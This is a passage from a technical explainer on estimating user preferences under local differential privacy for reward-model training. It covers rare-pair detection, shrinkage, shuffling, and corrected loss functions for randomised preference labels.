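On average, nine of those ten pairs would have only 200 holders. There are so many of these pairs that noise will raise some of their estimates by more than two standard deviations, enough to put them ahead of most of the pairs with 2,000 holders. The ten largest estimates would average about 5,300 users, while the true counts would average about 350. If the developer repeated the survey with new users, the estimates for the same ten pairs would fall to about 350 on average.

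This happens even though every estimate is unbiased. A calibrated estimate is right on average for a pair chosen in advance, but here the developer chose the pairs because their estimates were high. A developer who used the ranking to find the chatbot's worst responses would mostly fix categories that few people had complained about. The problem gets worse as the list grows, because more pairs can get high estimates by chance. Cormode and colleagues give this as a reason to avoid searching through very large lists.

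### Evidence from clicks and purchases

Wang and colleagues tested the threshold on the Kosarak dataset, a record of about 8 million clicks on 41,270 pages of a Hungarian news site. They treated each click as a separate report. At ε = 4, optimised local hashing found nearly 200 pages whose true and estimated counts both exceeded the threshold. RAPPOR found 75, and local hashing with two buckets found 36.

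Even the best method therefore reliably identified only about 0.5% of the pages, at a fairly weak level of privacy. By the formula, its threshold was about 3,700 clicks, but the average page had 194. The three methods differ in how noisy they are, so each had a different threshold and number of pages that could pass it.

With a fixed cut-off of 10,000 clicks, optimised local hashing found nearly 50 true pages at both ε = 4 and ε = 2, but the number of false ones rose from 3 to 14 at the lower ε. With a cut-off of 5,000 at ε = 4, it returned tens of false pages, while the two-bucket version returned thousands. Stronger privacy may therefore add many false items to the list of popular ones while removing few true ones.

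Mao and colleagues looked at small groups more directly, using a fifth of 45 million sales records from the Chinese retailer JD.com. Each record paired a label, the customer's age group, with an item, one of about 28,000 products. The task was to find the 20 best-selling products in each of five age groups at ε = 8. The groups had about 850,000, 4 million, 3 million, 314,000 and 170,000 records. Judging by the paper's listing order, the last two were customers aged 46 to 55 and those over 56.

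The joint scheme produced no results for these two groups, and Mao and colleagues concluded that the groups had too little data to be reliable. Separate reporting did better because it drew on products that were popular across all ages, including purchases whose age label the device had changed. Its answers for older customers therefore depended partly on what younger customers bought.

Noise probably does not fully explain the joint scheme's failure. For a small group, the rules for dropping candidates can matter as much as the privacy budget. If the server had counted all 140,000 pairs directly with OUE at ε = 8, the standard deviation would have been only about 106 records, and a best-seller among 170,000 records might well have stood out. Instead, the scheme narrows the list in rounds, and pairs from all the age groups compete for the same places. A favourite of the smallest group can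 have fewer sales than a middling product in the largest one. In a separate test at ε = 4, the joint scheme improved when the researchers asked for more products per group, which left more places on the list.

### Whose preferences are rare?

A pair can be rare because few people encounter the item or because few people share the judgement. Someone with an uncommon illness may ask questions that hardly anyone else asks. A user who wants formal, detailed answers may ask ordinary questions but dislike responses that most people like. Serious failures can also be rare, since developers have usually fixed the common ones.

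Reward models tend to serve such users poorly even without privacy noise. According to *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026), standard training gives a preference more influence the more often it appears in the data, so the majority's preferences dominate. Personalised reward models also tend to learn the majority's preferences when trained on everyone's data together (*PAFO*, 2026). *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) cites evidence that models systematically mispredict minority annotators even when they predict the majority well. It adds that the problem compounds because a user can be in the minority on formality, detail and style all at once.

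LDP makes this harder to correct. A developer with ordinary data can find 200 complaints about medical advice and give them more weight, even if they are a small part of the total. Giving private counts more weight also magnifies their noise. Multiplying the rare pair's estimate by 100 would raise its standard deviation from 1,919 to 191,900.

MaxMin-RLHF tries to protect the group that the model serves worst by training the language model to improve the lowest reward of any group. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) finds that when this group is also a small share of the annotators, the method needs too much data and gives poor results for both the minority and majority groups. Those results don't involve privacy noise. If the developer also had to learn each user's group through LDP, the shortage of data would be much worse. With five equal age groups, the rare pair's 200 holders would be split into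 40 per group, but each count would still have a standard deviation of about 1,919, so the same relative error would require 25 times as many users.

*From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) gives an example in which a group of 100 people has ten times as much relative privacy noise as a group of 10,000. That ratio fits local privacy when the developer knows who belongs to which group, because then only a group's own members add noise to its result. If membership is secret, both counts have about the same absolute error, so the smaller group has 100 times the relative error.

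The US census provides real-world evidence about small groups, though it uses central rather than local differential privacy. *Evaluating the Impacts of Swapping on the US Decennial Census* (2025) finds that differential privacy causes problematic relative errors in counts of small racial groups in rural areas. It also finds that swapping, the older practice of exchanging records between places, causes errors at least as large, even when only 2% of records are swapped. The earlier method therefore already measured small groups badly, and its errors were harder to quantify because the Census Bureau had not used a public formula for the noise.

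The calculations here are compatible with *(Local) Differential Privacy has NO Disparate Impact on Fairness* (2023), even though its title states the opposite conclusion. Fairness research usually measures how a model's decisions or errors differ between groups, and privacy noise need not widen those differences. The calculations here concern whether the developer can count a small group's preferences at all.

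The usual measures of accuracy can hide the problem. A developer who always guessed zero for the rare pair would be off by 200 users, far less than OUE's typical error of 1,919. Cormode and colleagues warn that when many answers are rare, a method can get a misleadingly low average error by guessing close to zero, so they also report the error for the 50 most common answers. This helps identify methods that miss popular answers, but a method that ignored every rare pair could still score well on both measures.

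## What can be done for rare pairs?

A developer can adjust the estimates after the reports arrive, or change what the devices send and who receives it. Adjusting the estimates can make them more accurate on average, but it can't show whether a particular rare pair has 200 holders or none. Telling those cases apart requires less noise, and reducing the noise requires asking a narrower question, weakening privacy or trusting another party.

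### Removing impossible counts

The developer knows that no pair has fewer than zero holders and that the counts of all the pairs add up to the number of users, but calibrated estimates often contradict these facts. *Locally Differentially Private Frequency Estimation with Consistency* (Wang, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues, 2019) compares ten ways to make the estimates satisfy one or both constraints.

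These adjustments use no privacy budget because they work only on the randomised reports and public facts. Each adjusted result can come from one or more possible reports. Each of those reports is at most e^ε times as likely under one true answer as under another, so the same limit applies to the adjusted result.

The simplest adjustment replaces negative estimates with zero. This always moves those estimates closer to the truth, but it only corrects estimates that are too low, so the adjusted estimates are too high on average. For a rough calculation, suppose the counts for the 1,000 pairs in the running example follow an exponential distribution with a mean and standard deviation of 1,000, so that many are small and a few are large. The adjusted estimates then add up to about 1.44 million users instead of a million.

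Another method shifts every estimate by the same amount so that they add up to the correct total. This introduces no bias and barely changes any single count, but it makes sums over many pairs more accurate. For example, the standard deviation of the total number of thumbs down falls from about 42,900 to 30,300.

A method called Norm-Sub subtracts the same constant from every estimate and replaces negative results with zero, choosing the constant so that the estimates add up to the correct total. Of all non-negative lists with that total, the result is the closest to the original estimates in squared distance. In the running example, the constant is about 720. The estimate for the rare pair, which has 200 holders, then averages about 530, and the estimate for the common pair averages 19,280 instead of 20,000.

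Wang and colleagues prove that any method that makes every count non-negative and the total correct must overestimate pairs with very few holders. Because the total is correct, the method must also underestimate other pairs by the same amount overall.

### How much the adjustments help

Wang and colleagues tested the methods on a million synthetic reports with 1,024 possible answers, and on emoji data with 884,427 reports and 1,573 emojis. Norm-Sub reduced the average squared error by a factor of about 10 on the synthetic data and 100 on the emoji data. A method that also assumed a few answers were very popular and most were rare did best on the synthetic data at ε = 1. It was as accurate as unadjusted estimates would be with about ten times as many users. But it had an advantage because the synthetic data did follow that pattern.

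Most of the improvement came from answers that hardly anyone gave, where an estimate near zero is almost right. For the most popular answers, Norm-Sub was less accurate than no adjustment. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend different methods for different purposes, and for estimating every answer on the list they suggest setting every estimate below a significance threshold to zero. This would reduce the rare pair's error from 1,919 users to 200, but only because the developer would record zero instead of trying to measure the pair.

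*Post-Processing in Local Differential Privacy* (Khodaie, Balioglu and Gursoy, 2025) compared seven adjustments across six LDP methods and six datasets. On census age data at ε = 0.5, the best adjustment nearly halved the total absolute error. The benefit shrank as ε grew, and no adjustment was best in every setting.

Khodaie and colleagues found that rescaling the positive estimates to add up to the correct total was often the best method for the age data, which seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' earlier finding that it performed badly. The shape of the data probably explains much of the difference. Rescaling takes the most from the largest counts, which does little harm when counts vary smoothly, as they do for age, but a lot when a few answers dominate. The newer benchmark's web and shopping data also provide little evidence about rare answers, because Khodaie and colleagues kept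 only the 128 most visited pages and the 256 best-selling products.

None of the ten methods that Wang and colleagues studied changes the order of the estimates. A developer who investigates the ten pairs with the highest complaint estimates will therefore choose the same ten as before, apart from ties at zero, and most of those pairs will still rank in the top ten by chance.

### Shrinking estimates towards what is plausible

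If most pairs have around 1,000 holders and a noisy estimate for one pair is 6,000, much of the excess is probably noise. Shrinkage moves such an estimate partway towards the average.

The simplest version is

new estimate = w × noisy estimate + (1 − w) × average count

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and S the standard deviation of the true counts around their average. The average squared error over all pairs is then w²σ² + (1 − w)²S², which is smallest when

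w = S² / (S² + σ²)

In the running example, σ is 1,919 and S is 1,000, so the best weight is about 0.21. This weight reduces the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) from 1,919 to 887.

The developer can estimate S from the 1,000 estimates themselves. Noise and true counts vary independently, so the variance of the estimates is roughly S² + σ². The developer can measure that variance and subtract σ², which is known from ε and the number of users. *Calibrate* (Jia and Gong, 2018) uses this idea to fit a distribution for the true counts, then replaces each estimate with the expected true count given that estimate. It proves that no other adjustment has a lower average squared error if the distribution is right.

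The following table compares these adjustments in the running example, using the exponential distribution of counts from above.

| Adjustment | Typical error over all pairs | Average estimate for 200 holders | Average estimate for 20,000 holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,919 | 200 | 20,000 |
| Negatives set to zero | 1,500 | 870 | 20,000 |
| Norm-Sub | 1,250 | 530 | 19,280 |
| Shrinkage with w = 0.21 | 887 | 830 | 5,060 |
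| Guessing 1,000 for every pair | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The estimate in the last row uses none of the reports, yet its error is only 13% higher than shrinkage's. Most of the improvement from shrinkage therefore comes from knowing the average rather than from what users reported.

Shrinkage also hides unusual preferences. The medical advice in the running example has 1,800 thumbs up and 200 thumbs down. The shrunken estimates average about 1,170 and 830, so 41% of the ratings appear negative instead of 10%. A reward model trained on those estimates would learn that users are nearly evenly split.

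Assuming a more realistic distribution can reduce how much the estimates for common pairs shrink. If the developer assumes an exponential distribution and follows Jia and Gong's rule, an estimate of 20,000 falls only to about 16,300, while an estimate of 200 rises to about 760. Jia and Gong assume a power law, which makes very large counts even more plausible, so they shrink large estimates less.

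They tested this on clicks from the Hungarian news site and on 908,576 supermarket purchases of 16,470 products. At ε = 1, their error was 16% lower on the clicks and 2.4% lower on the purchases than if they had set every estimate below the significance threshold to zero. At ε = 5, it was 97% and 65% lower. The method helped least when the noise was greatest because the developer has to learn the distribution from the same noisy counts. When they used the estimates to pick popular items, fewer of their picks were wrong, but they missed more of the popular items.

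### Why shrinkage can beat the lower bound

Pan's minimum error applies only to unbiased estimators, so it doesn't apply to shrinkage, which adds some bias to make the variance much smaller. An estimator's squared error is its variance plus the square of its bias. With w = 0.21, the standard deviation for any one pair falls from 1,919 users to about 410. For the rare pair, the bias is about 630 users, so the typical error is about 750.

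The minimum also describes the worst case, while shrinkage works well only when counts are close to what the developer expected. In the running example, shrinkage reduces the error for pairs with fewer than about 3,400 holders and increases it for the rest. For the common pair, the typical error rises to about 15,000.

Shrinkage doesn't make it easier to tell 200 holders from none. It reduces the noise to 21% of its former size, but the difference between the two average estimates also shrinks to 21%, from 200 users to about 43, so the difference is still only a tenth of the noise.

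### A coarser list

Merging rare categories strengthens the signal, because with OUE the noise in any one count is 1,919 users however broad the category is. Merging ten pairs with 200 holders each into one pair with 2,000 cuts the relative error from 960% to 96%. To reach 10%, the developer would have to merge 96 such pairs. The developer could then estimate how many people disliked advice on any of 96 subjects, but couldn't tell which advice needs fixing.

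The devices should do the merging before they report. If the developer adds ten separate estimates afterwards, their noise adds up too, and the total has a standard deviation of about 6,070 users.

Merging works best if users feel similarly about the merged responses. If one medicine gets terrible advice and nine others get good advice, the combined figure may look acceptable. The developer can choose sensible groups from public information, such as medical subject headings, without using any privacy budget. The next section covers a related idea, pooling similar responses through a shared reward model.

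### Finding the frequent items first

If a list is too long to count in full, some users can help find the popular items and the rest can report on those. The prefix search described earlier (Wang et al., 2017) finds the popular items by keeping the most common beginnings of the answers and extending them in each round.

Wang and colleagues show that the search should use as few groups of users as possible, because smaller groups give noisier estimates. With ten groups, the standard deviation in the running example would rise from 1,919 users to about 6,070. Using fewer groups means checking more candidates in each round, but they found that the benefit of larger groups outweighs the extra checking.

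The search can miss the most common item even without noise. Suppose there are eight items, labelled 000 to 111, and 100 users. Item 000 has 28 users, the other three items beginning with 0 have 4 each, and the four beginning with 1 have 15 each. So 40 users have an item beginning with 0, and 60 have one beginning with 1. If the server keeps only the more common beginning, it drops 000 in the first round. The beginning it keeps is a false positive, meaning that it is common but doesn't lead to the most common item.

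Mao and colleagues reduce this problem by randomly regrouping the remaining candidates in each round, so that a popular item isn't always counted with the same unpopular ones. In their eight-item example, the ordinary search always misses the top item, while random grouping finds it with probability 0.857.

They also use a fifth of the users to find candidates that are popular across all labels, then use the rest to search within each label. On the anime data, with labels and items reported separately, this change alone raised the fraction of the true top 20 titles that the method found only from 0.159 to 0.165. All their improvements together raised it to 0.358, or about seven titles. The method did much worse on synthetic data in which the labels had no popular items in common, which suggests it would struggle to find what an unusual group of users dislikes.

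Frequent-item search does little for rare pairs because it discards them by design. Even the pairs it keeps gain little accuracy. Suppose 200,000 users in the running example help choose five pairs, and the other 800,000 use generalised randomised response on those five plus "other". The standard deviation for a listed pair would be about 1,700 users instead of 1,919. With only 1,000 pairs, the developer could count them all directly and skip the search.

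A short list is more useful if the developer chooses pairs for their importance. A developer worried about one kind of medical advice could ask every device a yes/no question about it, which would halve the standard deviation to 960. But the 200 complaints would still be far too few to detect.

### Asking about an assigned item

The developer can reduce the noise much further by no longer hiding which item each person judged. Then only the 2,000 people who judged the medical advice add noise to its result, and the standard deviation falls to 43 users.

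The developer can also choose which category each user rates. If 10% of a category's ratings are thumbs down, about 9,200 ratings are enough to measure that share to within a tenth of its value. A million users could therefore rate about 108 categories this accurately, including ones that rarely come up in real conversations. If users rated only what they happened to see, common categories would get far more ratings than necessary and rare ones too few.

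How much privacy users lose this way depends on where the item comes from. If the server records that a user judged a response from their own conversation about a medicine, that record is sensitive whatever the verdict was. Mao and colleagues reject label-only protection for their own task because both parts of the pair are sensitive there. If the developer instead shows a randomly chosen user a prepared response about the medicine, the assignment reveals nothing about that user's health.

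However, random assignment changes what the developer measures. Most people rating the advice won't take the medicine and may not notice what is wrong with it. If the developer selects people who do take it, the assignment becomes sensitive.

### Trusting a curator or several servers

The central model, in which a trusted curator adds noise only to the totals, reduces noise the most. A user who switches from one pair to another changes two counts by 1 each, so the standard Laplace mechanism adds noise with a scale of 2/ε to each count. At ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 2√2, or about 3 users. The developer could then count the rare pair's 200 holders with a standard error of about 1.4%.

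Secure aggregation is meant to give similar accuracy without a single curator who sees everything. For example, a device can split each number in its answer into two parts that look random on their own, and send one part to each of two servers. Each server adds up the parts it receives, and the servers combine only their totals. If they also jointly add noise before revealing the result, neither learns any individual answer unless they collude.

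Murakami, Sei and Eriguchi (2026), in *Fully Oblivious Differential Privacy for Frequency Estimation in the Augmented Shuffle Model*, note that such methods can come close to the accuracy of central differential privacy but need several servers that communicate with one another. One protocol they cite needs four rounds of communication between two servers, both of which must follow it correctly.

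A developer can also ask for volunteers. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes BLENDER, which combines data from users who trust the company with randomised reports from everyone else. If a random 1% of the users in the running example (10,000 people) gave true answers to a central curator, the scaled-up estimate for the rare pair would have a standard deviation of about 320 users, including the curator's noise at ε = 1. The developer would learn more about the pair from this sample than from a million local reports. But volunteers are not a random sample, and people who trust a company with their medical questions may differ from those who don't.

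### Shuffling the reports

In the shuffle model, devices send their reports to a shuffler, which removes the senders' identities and mixes the reports before passing them to the developer. The developer doesn't know who sent which report, so each device can add much less noise.

If the question is yes/no, for example, shuffling lets the developer learn only how many people said "yes". One person's answer can change that number by at most 1, so a small number of false answers is enough to hide that answer. Without a shuffler, each report has to be deniable on its own.

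The guarantee is usually slightly weaker than ε-differential privacy. The probability of any set of results may exceed the usual e^ε limit by up to δ, a number that should be far smaller than one divided by the number of users. If δ is zero, shuffling a single message from each user has no advantage over LDP.

*Minimax Binary Counting under Shuffle Privacy* (Shvets, 2026) derives the smallest possible error for yes/no counts as the number of users becomes very large. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁹, the formulas require about 58 false answers in total, regardless of how many people take part. The standard deviation is about 8 users, compared with 960 for a million users under LDP. The paper also shows that other ways of reporting sometimes have lower error than ordinary randomised response, but in the worked example the squared error falls by only about 1.5%, and δ is 0.46, far too large for real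 use.

The low noise depends heavily on the shuffler. With a million users, each device would send a false answer only about 0.0058% of the time. If the shuffler revealed who sent each report, the remaining protection would be a local ε of nearly 10.

Shuffling also works for a long list. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Single-message Shuffle Differential Privacy Protocol for Accurate Distribution Estimation*, describe an existing protocol called Pure, in which each device sends its true answer along with one or more random dummy answers. The shuffler mixes all the answers, and the developer subtracts the expected number of dummies. With m possible answers, n users and s dummies per user,

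ε = √(14m·ln(2/δ) / (ns − 1))

In the running example, one dummy per user gives ε ≈ 0.55 at δ = 10⁻⁹. Each pair receives about 1,000 dummies, with a standard deviation of 32, so the developer could estimate the rare pair's count at 200, give or take 32. OUE at the same ε would be more than 100 times as noisy.

Li and colleagues designed a protocol for numbers, such as incomes, where neighbouring values are related. Each user sends one message, and the protocol had almost half the error of the methods they compared it with at very small values of ε, such as 0.01. It would suit ratings on a long scale better than unrelated response categories.

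### Who checks the shuffler?

A developer who secretly controls some of the users can recognise their reports and remove them from the mix, leaving less noise to hide everyone else. In an example from Murakami and colleagues with 600,000 users and δ = 10⁻¹², ε rises from 1 to 7.2 when 10% of users collude. The jump is probably so large because the theorem behind the lower figure requires a minimum number of honest users, and below that the guarantee comes only from the devices' own randomisation. Pure is less fragile, since by the formula above, losing 10% of the dummies in the running example raises ε only from 0.55 to 0.58.

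Murakami and colleagues prefer a shuffler that also discards some answers at random and adds dummy answers itself, so that colluding users can't remove the noise. Li and colleagues object that this requires more trust in the shuffler, because privacy fails completely if someone tampers with those extra steps.

Murakami and colleagues run the shuffler inside a trusted processor, a protected part of a chip whose contents even the server's administrators can't read directly. Administrators may still learn something from which parts of memory the program uses, so the shuffler's algorithms hide those patterns too. With 100 million users and 100 million items, the algorithms took 16 hours or less, compared with about 270 days for a central count protected in the same way. The time for the central count should grow roughly with the number of users multiplied by the number of items, so it would take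 seconds in the running example. The developer could then have central accuracy without a shuffler, if users trust the chip.

### Less noise, or only smaller errors?

The table shows how well each approach can distinguish 200 holders of the rare pair from none. The last column divides 200 by the standard deviation. For shrinkage, it divides the reduced signal by the reduced noise. A value of 2 or more would be reasonable evidence that the pair has holders, if the developer chose the pair in advance.

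| Approach | Standard deviation (users) | Who could learn more than under LDP | Signal divided by noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint local reports, ε = 1 | 1,919 | nobody | 0.10 |
| The same, with shrinkage | 410, plus bias | nobody | 0.10 |
| One yes/no question for everyone, ε = 1 | 960 | nobody | 0.21 |
| Volunteers, 1% of users, ε = 1 | 320 | the curator, about volunteers | 0.63 |
| Label only, ε = 1 | 43 | the developer, about the item | 4.7 |
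| Shuffled with dummies, ε ≈ 0.55 | 32 | the shuffler | 6.3 |
| Central curator, ε = 1 | 3 | the curator | 71 |

Like shrinkage, Norm-Sub and thresholds reduce the average error without making the rare pair easier to detect. They are still worth using when the developer needs sensible counts for the whole list. A developer who needs to find rare complaints must choose between revealing the item and trusting someone other than the user's own device.

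## How do noisy counts and noisy labels enter reward-model training?

A developer can train a reward model on private feedback in two ways. The first is to estimate how many users hold each label-item pair, turn the counts into scores, and train the model to predict those scores. This works even when the item is secret. The second is to train directly on the individual randomised labels, using a loss function (the penalty that training reduces) that accounts for the randomisation. This requires knowing which response each label is about, so it suits label differential privacy.

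### Turning counts into scores

Suppose U users gave a category of responses a thumbs up and D gave it a thumbs down. The share of thumbs up is U/(U + D). The log-odds, ln(U/D), are a natural score because applying the sigmoid function σ to them gives this share. For comparisons between two responses, the same calculation gives the difference between their Bradley-Terry scores.

Calibrated counts are right on average, but scores calculated from them are not, because errors that cancel out in a count need not cancel out after a division or a logarithm. Suppose the developer knows that U is 20,000 and estimates D, which is really 10,000, as 8,000 half the time and 12,000 the other half. The estimate of D is right on average, but the ratio U/D is either 2.5 or 1.67, which averages 2.08 instead of 2, and the log-odds are either 0.92 or 0.51, which averages 0.71 instead of 0.69.

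If both counts have noise with standard deviation s, the bias in the log-odds is roughly

(s²/2) × (1/D² − 1/U²)

The smaller count causes most of the bias, so the conversion tends to exaggerate whichever preference users have.

Shoham and Ligett (2025) point out in *Differentially private ratio statistics* that the ratio of two noisy counts has no finite average if the noise follows a normal or Laplace distribution, because the denominator can be arbitrarily close to zero. To avoid this, they replace any denominator below 1 with 1. They also state that the average ratio is smaller than the true one, but for independent positive counts it is larger, as in the example above and in their own formula for the bias.

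With U = 20,000 and D = 10,000 in the running example, the bias is small. Under the joint scheme at ε = 1, s is about 1,919 for both counts, and the log-odds average about 0.71. The random error matters much more. Shoham and Ligett (2026), in *Differentially Private Confidence Intervals for Relative Risk and Odds Ratio*, give the part of the variance that comes from privacy noise:

s² × (1/U² + 1/D²)

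This gives a standard deviation of about 0.21. The estimated log-odds will fall between about 0.27 and 1.11 in 95% of surveys, which corresponds to a thumbs-up share of 57% to 75%. The developer can be confident that most users like the category, but can't tell whether they like it slightly or a lot.

### When the counts are small

Now suppose the category has 200 thumbs up and 100 thumbs down. The true log-odds are still 0.69, and the noise is still 1,919 users per count. In about 72% of surveys, at least one of the two estimates will be zero or negative, so the log-odds are undefined. Both are negative in 22% of surveys, and a program that divides before taking the logarithm would then return a meaningless score. In the 28% of surveys where both estimates are positive, the score has the correct sign only about 51% of the time.

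Raising every low count to 1 makes the score computable, but it can produce extreme values. If the estimates are 1,500 up and −600 down, the score becomes ln(1,500/1), or 7.3, which implies that 99.9% of users approve. The common category scores only about 0.7. A language model trained to seek high rewards would then favour the categories the developer knows least about.

When a trusted curator adds a fixed amount of noise, privacy affects ratios most where the data were already too thin for a reliable answer, as Shoham and Ligett conclude. With 200 thumbs up and 100 down at ε = 1, sampling error would contribute about 0.015 to the variance of the log-odds, and the curator's noise about 0.001. Under LDP, the noise grows with the number of users, so it can ruin estimates that would otherwise have been very precise. Even with 20,000 thumbs up and 10,000 down, it contributes about 300 times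 as much variance as sampling error does.

### Weighting scores and dropping categories

A developer who fits a model to these scores can weight each score by the inverse of its variance. A category with 2,000 thumbs up and 1,000 down then gets a hundredth of the weight of a category with 20,000 thumbs up and 10,000 down. It would get a tenth if sampling error were the only noise.

However, the developer doesn't know the true counts, and weights based on the estimates favour categories whose counts are overestimated by chance. A rare category can then get a large weight even though its score is unreliable. The developer can more safely base the weights on other information, such as how often each category comes up in its own tests.

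Dropping uncertain categories raises a similar problem. The significance threshold in the running example is about 7,470 users. If the developer requires both estimated counts to exceed it, a category with 20,000 thumbs up and 500 thumbs down will almost never qualify, because too few people dislike it. A category with 20,000 up and 5,000 down will qualify about 10% of the time, and only when noise inflates the estimated thumbs down. Its estimated log-odds will then average about 0.9 instead of the true 1.4.

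A threshold on the total number of ratings avoids most of this. For the category with 500 thumbs down, the developer can keep the share of thumbs up and cap it below 100%. That share is 98%, with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. The reward model will also still score responses in a dropped category, using whatever it learned from other categories.

A better option is to put the estimated counts, Û and D̂, directly into the training loss. For a category with score r, the loss is

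−Û·ln σ(r) − D̂·ln σ(−r)

For any given scores, the loss is a sum of the noisy counts with fixed weights, so it is correct on average. If each category has its own independent score, the loss is still lowest at ln(Û/D̂), which gives no improvement. The loss helps when categories share parameters, because their counts are then combined before the logarithm is taken. The developer must also limit the size of the scores, because if D̂ is negative, the loss keeps falling as r rises and training would push the score towards infinity.

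### What ordinary training does with randomised labels

Under label differential privacy, the developer knows responses A and B and receives a report z (+1 for A, −1 for B), which is true with probability α = e^ε/(1 + e^ε). If r is the score of A minus the score of B, the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss is

ℓ(z) = −ln σ(z·r)

With many reports on the same two responses, this loss is lowest when σ(r) equals the share of reports for A. If a fraction P of users really prefer A, that share is

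(2α − 1)P + (1 − α)

As in the earlier yes/no survey, the uncorrected share is too close to one half, so the reward model learns too small a reward gap. If two-thirds of users prefer A, it learns a gap of 0.31 at ε = 1 instead of 0.69.

Large gaps shrink by a larger proportion. If 99% of users prefer A, the true gap is 4.6 and the model learns a gap of 0.98. However strong the preference, the odds among the reports can't exceed α/(1 − α), which equals e^ε, so the learned gap can't exceed ε.

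Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2024), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, prove that randomisation leaves at most a fraction α of the true log-odds, which is 73% at ε = 1. The exact limit is lower, at 2α − 1, which is 46% at ε = 1.

If A still scores above B, the shrinkage matters little to a developer who only wants to pick the better of two responses that users have compared many times. But developers usually combine several rewards, as Meta did when it trained on Love reactions alongside helpfulness and safety. Shrinking one reward reduces its influence relative to the others. Multiplying the shrunken reward by a constant would not fully restore the balance, because the shrinkage isn't uniform.

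Label smoothing, a common remedy for unreliable labels, makes the problem worse. It treats each report as partly a vote for the other response, with the loss α·ℓ(z) + (1 − α)·ℓ(−z). This helps keep a model from fitting individual labels too closely, but it moves the share of votes for each response towards one half, which the privacy noise has already done once. The table shows the gap a model would learn from unlimited data when the true gap is 0.69.

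| ε | Ordinary loss | Label smoothing | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.69 |

### The corrected loss

To remove the shrinkage, the developer needs a loss L(z) that depends only on the randomised report but equals the clean loss on average. If the true label is +1, the device sends +1 with probability α and −1 otherwise. If the true label is −1, the probabilities are reversed. L must therefore satisfy two equations:

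α·L(+1) + (1 − α)·L(−1) = ℓ(+1)

(1 − α)·L(+1) + α·L(−1) = ℓ(−1)

To solve for L(+1), multiply the upper equation by α and the lower one by (1 − α), then subtract. This leaves (α² − (1 − α)²)·L(+1) on the left, and α² − (1 − α)² simplifies to 2α − 1. By symmetry, the solution for either report is

L(z) = [α·ℓ(z) − (1 − α)·ℓ(−z)] / (2α − 1)

To check this, suppose the true label is y. The average corrected loss is α·L(y) + (1 − α)·L(−y). The coefficients of ℓ(−y) have numerators −α(1 − α) and +α(1 − α), so they cancel. The coefficients of ℓ(y) add up to (α² − (1 − α)²)/(2α − 1) = 1, so the average is ℓ(y).

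Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) derive this loss for direct preference optimisation in *Provably Robust DPO* and show that it also works for training a reward model. They assume the developer knows how often labels are wrong. The developer has to guess or tune that rate for ordinary annotation errors, but can calculate it from ε under LDP. The calculated rate covers only the flips made by the device, not users' own mistakes.

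At ε = 1, the corrected loss is 1.58 times the ordinary loss for the reported label minus 0.58 times the loss for the opposite label. Calibrating a single report gives the same weights, since a report for A counts as (1 − 0.269)/0.462 = 1.58 votes for A and −0.58 votes for B. The corrected loss is therefore the count-weighted loss from earlier, applied to one report at a time.

It also has a simpler form. Since ℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + z·r,

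L(z) = ℓ(z) − z·r/(e^ε − 1)

The correction adds a constant push towards the reported winner. The push is 0.58 at ε = 1 and 0.02 at ε = 4. It goes in the wrong direction when a report is false, but true reports are more common, so on average the pushes restore the gap that randomisation removed.

The correction removes bias but makes the loss noisier. Randomisation gives the corrected loss for one comparison a variance of e^ε/(e^ε − 1)² × r², or 0.92r² at ε = 1. The factor of 0.92 is also the variance per user of a private yes/no count.

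The corrected loss can also fall below zero without limit. If a response appears in a single comparison, has its own independent score, and the report favours it, raising its score always reduces the corrected loss. With more comparisons, the same thing happens whenever the calibrated share is above 100% or below 0%. The theory avoids this by assuming a maximum size for the model's parameters. In practice, the developer can cap the scores, penalise large ones or stop training early.

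### Putting the noise inside the model

Another solution leaves the reports alone and changes what the model predicts. The reward model still produces a gap r for the users' true preferences, but the training procedure calculates how likely the randomised report would be under that gap:

−ln[(2α − 1)·σ(z·r) + (1 − α)]

This noise-aware loss is the correct likelihood for the reports the developer receives, and with unlimited data its minimum is at the true gap. It does not equal the clean loss on average, and *Provably Robust DPO* counts that as a drawback.

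Chowdhury and colleagues could guarantee good results for the noise-aware loss only when ε was larger than the largest possible gap between two scores. At smaller ε, where privacy is stronger, the loss may not be convex, and their proof needs convexity. They introduced the corrected loss for reward estimation because it has the same curvature as the ordinary loss at every ε.

Weng, He and Zhou (2025) show in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* that the noise-aware loss achieves a near-optimal rate at every ε, so the failure was in the proof. In small tests at ε = 0.5, they found little difference between this loss, the corrected loss and a squared-error version.

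The choice between the two losses is therefore mostly practical. The corrected loss is easier to optimise when the reward is a simple weighted sum of features. The noise-aware loss limits the effect of one misleading report, because each report's loss lies between 0.31 and 1.31 at ε = 1. For a single pair of responses with its own score, both losses give the same answer as calibrating the votes and taking the log-odds, provided the calibrated share is between 0% and 100%.

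### How rare responses borrow from similar ones

A reward model calculates scores from features of the text, using the same parameters for all responses. Training on a comparison of two responses about one medicine can therefore also change the scores of responses about another medicine.

Suppose 50 users compare a rare response with an alternative at ε = 1. An estimate of the share who prefer the rare response, based on these reports alone, has a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. If 100 similar responses each have 50 comparisons and users feel the same way about all of them, a shared parameter can be estimated from all 5,000 reports, and the standard deviation falls to 1.5 points.

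Suppose users prefer 99 of these responses 60% of the time, but the last one recommends a dangerous dose and wins only 20% of its comparisons. The pooled estimate is 59.6%, which is very precise but about 40 points too high for the response that matters most. More data of the same kind will not fix this unless the model has a feature that separates the dangerous response from the others. For a response with 50 comparisons, pooling helps only if its true share is within about 15 points of the group's.

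The formal guarantees have the same limit. They usually assume that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces users' true preferences. Weng and colleagues note that if none does, the error bound gains an extra term for the mismatch. That term depends on the model and does not disappear as the number of reports grows.

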